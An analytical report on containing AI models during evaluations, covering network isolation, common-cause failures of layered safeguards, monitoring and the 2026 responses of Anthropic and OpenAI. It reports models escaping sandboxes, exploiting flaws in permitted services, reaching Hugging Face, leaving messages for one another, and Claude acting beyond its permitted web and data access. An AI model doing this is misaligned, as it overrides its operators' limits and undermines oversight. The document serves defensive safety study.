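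Developers can also control outbound traffic centrally. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all of it by default, so somebody has to request a connection for any new workload that needs one. At a typical plant, by contrast, different people have added links over decades, and no single team could list them all. Central separation also seems to have protected Anthropic's sensitive internal systems and customer data when another boundary failed. The models in the evaluations covered by its July report reached the internet, but Anthropic says the evaluations ran on infrastructure with no access to those systems or data.

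The best argument against using industrial rates is that developers can test software environments automatically and quickly. A program can try to reach an outside address from every machine in an environment within seconds. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean checks would put the failure rate below 0.1%, provided the environments were independent and the check found every path out. A developer could run that many checks overnight, while an inspector who visited one plant every working day would need about 12 years.

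Even an imperfect check helps a great deal. If 5% of environments have an open path and the check finds 80% of those paths, repairing them leaves 1% of environments open. Plant operators could never run such checks often, partly because a careless scan can crash old controllers.

These advantages help only if developers use them. Anthropic concedes that its large security effort in the spring missed evaluations, especially those that other companies ran. Central control of Anthropic's clusters did not help secure an environment that Irregular had built. Central control also means that one wrong setting can expose every system at once, whereas a mistake at one plant usually affects only that plant.

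The industrial rates therefore shouldn't apply directly, though the reasons behind them do. Test environments take little effort to check, which justifies a lower estimate, such as the 1% to 10% given earlier. An isolated research centre with hundreds of staff, daily deliveries of data and links to other offices is more like a classified military network, for which the estimate was 2% to 30%.

Better evidence could settle much of this. Developers could publish how many environments they checked before use, who built them, and how many had an open path. They could also plant faults and report what share the check found. For isolated research centres, outsiders would have to inspect a random sample without warning. Ten inspections that found no unknown path would nearly rule out a rate of 30%, which would produce that result only 3% of the time, but they could not distinguish 2% from 10%.

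### When the contained system looks for a way out

An unknown path into a power plant can stay harmless for decades because nothing happens to use it. Suppose 5% of systems have an unknown path, and something crosses each path once every 50 years. Then 0.1% of all systems have a crossing in a year. Now suppose each system contains an AI model that looks for a path and succeeds 80% of the time if there is one. With no new connections, crossings then occur at 4% of systems, 40 times as many.

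For a model that searches this well, the crossing rate is close to the share of systems that have an open path. A record of few past crossings, like that of nuclear plants, therefore offers little reassurance. The important number is how many systems have a path, and operators have measured that least.

Developers run the same evaluation thousands of times, so models may eventually use even a path out that is hard to find. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. OpenAI warns that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) can persist across tasks and share discoveries, so one agent's success can shorten the search for the others.

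A more capable model can also use more paths out. An inspector looks for cables, modems and careless firewall rules. In OpenAI's tests, the models exploited previously unknown flaws in a service they had permission to use. An inspector would probably have considered that environment isolated from the internet. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that, for a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Whether a path exists therefore depends partly on the ability of whoever is looking for it, so an environment that contained one model may not contain a more capable one.

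Models seem to search mostly when they can't finish their task. OpenAI used a set of 898 exercises, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Its models had improvised a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the exercises they discussed came from those 198. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. Harder exercises would naturally attract more discussion, but the size of the difference suggests that a developer can prevent much of the searching by removing impossible tasks.

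A model that searches for connections also leaves evidence defenders can detect, including failed connection attempts and often written reasoning, whereas a forgotten modem gives no sign that it exists. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. The estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying the incident.

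### Three safeguards that each fail 5% of the time

Suppose an evaluation environment has three safeguards: a sealed network, a model that obeys its instructions to stay inside, and a monitor that stops any run that goes too far. Each fails 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a common-cause failure that defeats all three at once. The chance becomes

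0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 = 0.0101, or about 1 in 99.

A common cause that occurs only 1% of the time makes all three safeguards about 80 times more likely to fail together. A developer that set up 1,000 environments a year would expect all three to fail in about ten of them, compared with one every eight years if the failures were independent.

Improving the individual safeguards barely helps once there is a common cause.

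| Safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | With a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three, each failing 5% of the time | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 99 |
| Three, each failing 2.5% of the time | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Eight, each failing 5% of the time | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in 100 |

The last row has as many layers as RAND asks for at SL5. If a common cause defeats all eight layers 1% of the time, the five extra layers add almost no protection, so RAND's requirement that the layers be "independent" matters more than their number. Reducing the common cause from 1% to 0.1% would help far more than adding five layers. With only three layers, it would lower the risk to about 1 in 890.

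In Irregular's tests, the false belief that the network was isolated weakened the other safeguards too. It led to the misleading prompt and may explain why nobody watched the traffic in real time.

Emergency access can also defeat multiple safeguards at once. Experts told RAND that even organisations with several layers of protection may give certain employees "break glass" accounts that bypass all of them, so an intruder who steals such an account has to defeat only one safeguard.

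Safeguards that share no parts can also fail together, because some models are more capable than others. Suppose 90% of models defeat each safeguard 1% of the time, and the other 10% defeat each one 41% of the time. The average failure rate is still 5%, but the chance that all three fail is 1 in 145, because a model that defeats one safeguard is more likely to defeat the others. A developer that measured each safeguard separately and multiplied the results would put the chance at 1 in 8,000.

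Using different suppliers removes some common causes of failure. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. The US government guidance they build on warns that this diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised settings. If the same engineer configures both devices from the same wrong diagram, using two suppliers may not help.

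Testing all the safeguards together gives a more reliable estimate of how often they all fail than multiplying their separate failure rates. About 300 independent trials without a joint failure would show that the combined rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 8,000 would take about 24,000 such trials, so a developer that claims a rate that low is probably assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

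### The safeguards of 2026

At the end of August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules. In October it also cut live internet access from its internal evaluations. OpenAI has been rebuilding its research network on the assumption that any single machine or service may already be compromised. The table shows which routes each of the main measures affects.

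| Safeguard | Route it closes | What it leaves open | Cost to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet by default (Anthropic's partners) | A connection left on by mistake | The link to the model; approved exceptions | Models can't download tools |
| A check before every evaluation (Anthropic's partners) | Faulty settings in a new environment | Paths the check doesn't try | Staff time and computing |
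| Real-time monitoring (both developers) | None, but it can stop a crossing early | Harm that looks like part of the exercise | False alarms end valid runs |
| No live internet in internal evaluations (Anthropic) | Deliberate access to real websites | Use outside evaluations; faulty settings | No tests on the live web |
| Network hardening (OpenAI) | Indirect routes through shared services | Approved destinations and cached web pages | Models have fewer tools and sites |

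Anthropic's default setup for partners directly addresses the fault at Irregular. It allows only one outside connection, to the interface that the partner's software uses to communicate with the model, and it requires the access keys for that interface to stay outside the environment. This is still logical isolation, so it depends on correct settings.

The check before each evaluation is therefore the more important rule. It would have caught the open environments if it had covered the target machines as well as the model's own. Anthropic also wants the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox before a run, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access. This is the right test because it shows whether a system that looks for a way out can find one. But it relies on the model to try its best and report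 what it finds, so a partner would be wise to repeat the test with a different model.

Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each task can be solved, which should reduce searching, and to write limits as instructions. A prompt should include "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and may convince the model that real websites are simulated. Using an instruction makes the prompt less dependent on the network, which removes part of the common cause in Irregular's tests.

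The rules are weaker on enforcement because they don't require anyone outside the partner to confirm that the checks took place. Sellafield's regulator accepted similar assurances about annual tests that were never carried out.

Monitoring covers failures that nobody predicted. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and suspicious. The classifier blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's partners must watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout each run.

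False alarms are the main difficulty. If one run in 23,500 does harm and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of runs, staff will see about 235 false alarms for every real one, and they may stop taking alerts seriously. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives. At OpenAI, staff who investigated an alert in June decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI has since made a clear improvement. It now expects its teams to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

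Anthropic's October decision addressed a different problem. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than those it reported in the summer and judges that they had minimal effect.

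*Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut internet access for all its evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes a narrower cut, to live web access in internal evaluations. On either account, the cut would not cover employees' everyday use of Claude, where some of the behaviour had occurred.

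ComplexDiscovery distinguishes between a model that acts outside its permitted scope and one that escapes a sandbox. Cutting off the access a model was meant to have prevents much of the harm from acting out of scope, but it prevents harm from an escape only if the cut is complete, which somebody still has to check.

OpenAI's hardening is the most relevant to indirect paths. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through one that supplies stored copies of web pages for particular tasks. They run in virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster. Further controls should prevent a compromised workload from changing its own boundary. OpenAI is also replacing or restricting the remaining shared services, and developing tools that use its own models to test the boundary regularly.

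The two sets of controls should help if they are independent, but both belong to one company, and OpenAI has not published how often they fail separately or together. The regular tests can find a gap that someone opens after the first inspection, but they will not find gaps in a partner's environment unless the partner runs them too. In August OpenAI promised to review how it sets isolation and monitoring requirements for outside testers, and reported that Irregular was writing a paper on safe practice.

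### What sealed tests fail to measure

A sealed test may underestimate how dangerous a model is. Real attackers can download tools and read about recent software flaws, which is why AISI had given its models internet access. Stricter containment makes a test safer, but if it causes a model to fail an exercise for lack of a common program, the developer may release the model with weaker protection than it needs.

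Developers can recover some of the realism by installing common tools beforehand or supplying stored copies of websites. Any service that supplies these is a possible path out, as OpenAI's package service was, so it needs the same testing as the rest of the boundary. Developers also can't use stored pages to learn how a model behaves on a real website that changes in response to its actions.

The choice of instructions creates a similar conflict. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the exercise could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Testing under those conditions shows how the product is likely to behave, but it is less suitable for finding out the most a model can do, because testers deliberately remove protections to measure that. A developer probably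 needs both kinds of test, with the strictest isolation for the one that removes protections.

Containment can also cause delays. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for less than six weeks and some higher-risk training for several weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or legally required, to delay it if they see signs of trouble. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that they expected to reduce productivity and collaboration the most, so such delays may be hard to sustain if competitors don't accept them too.

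Anthropic's partner rules still allow internet access where a test needs it, provided the company and its partner can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. AISI's experience suggests that detection is harder, since its staff took far longer to notice the activity than to stop it.
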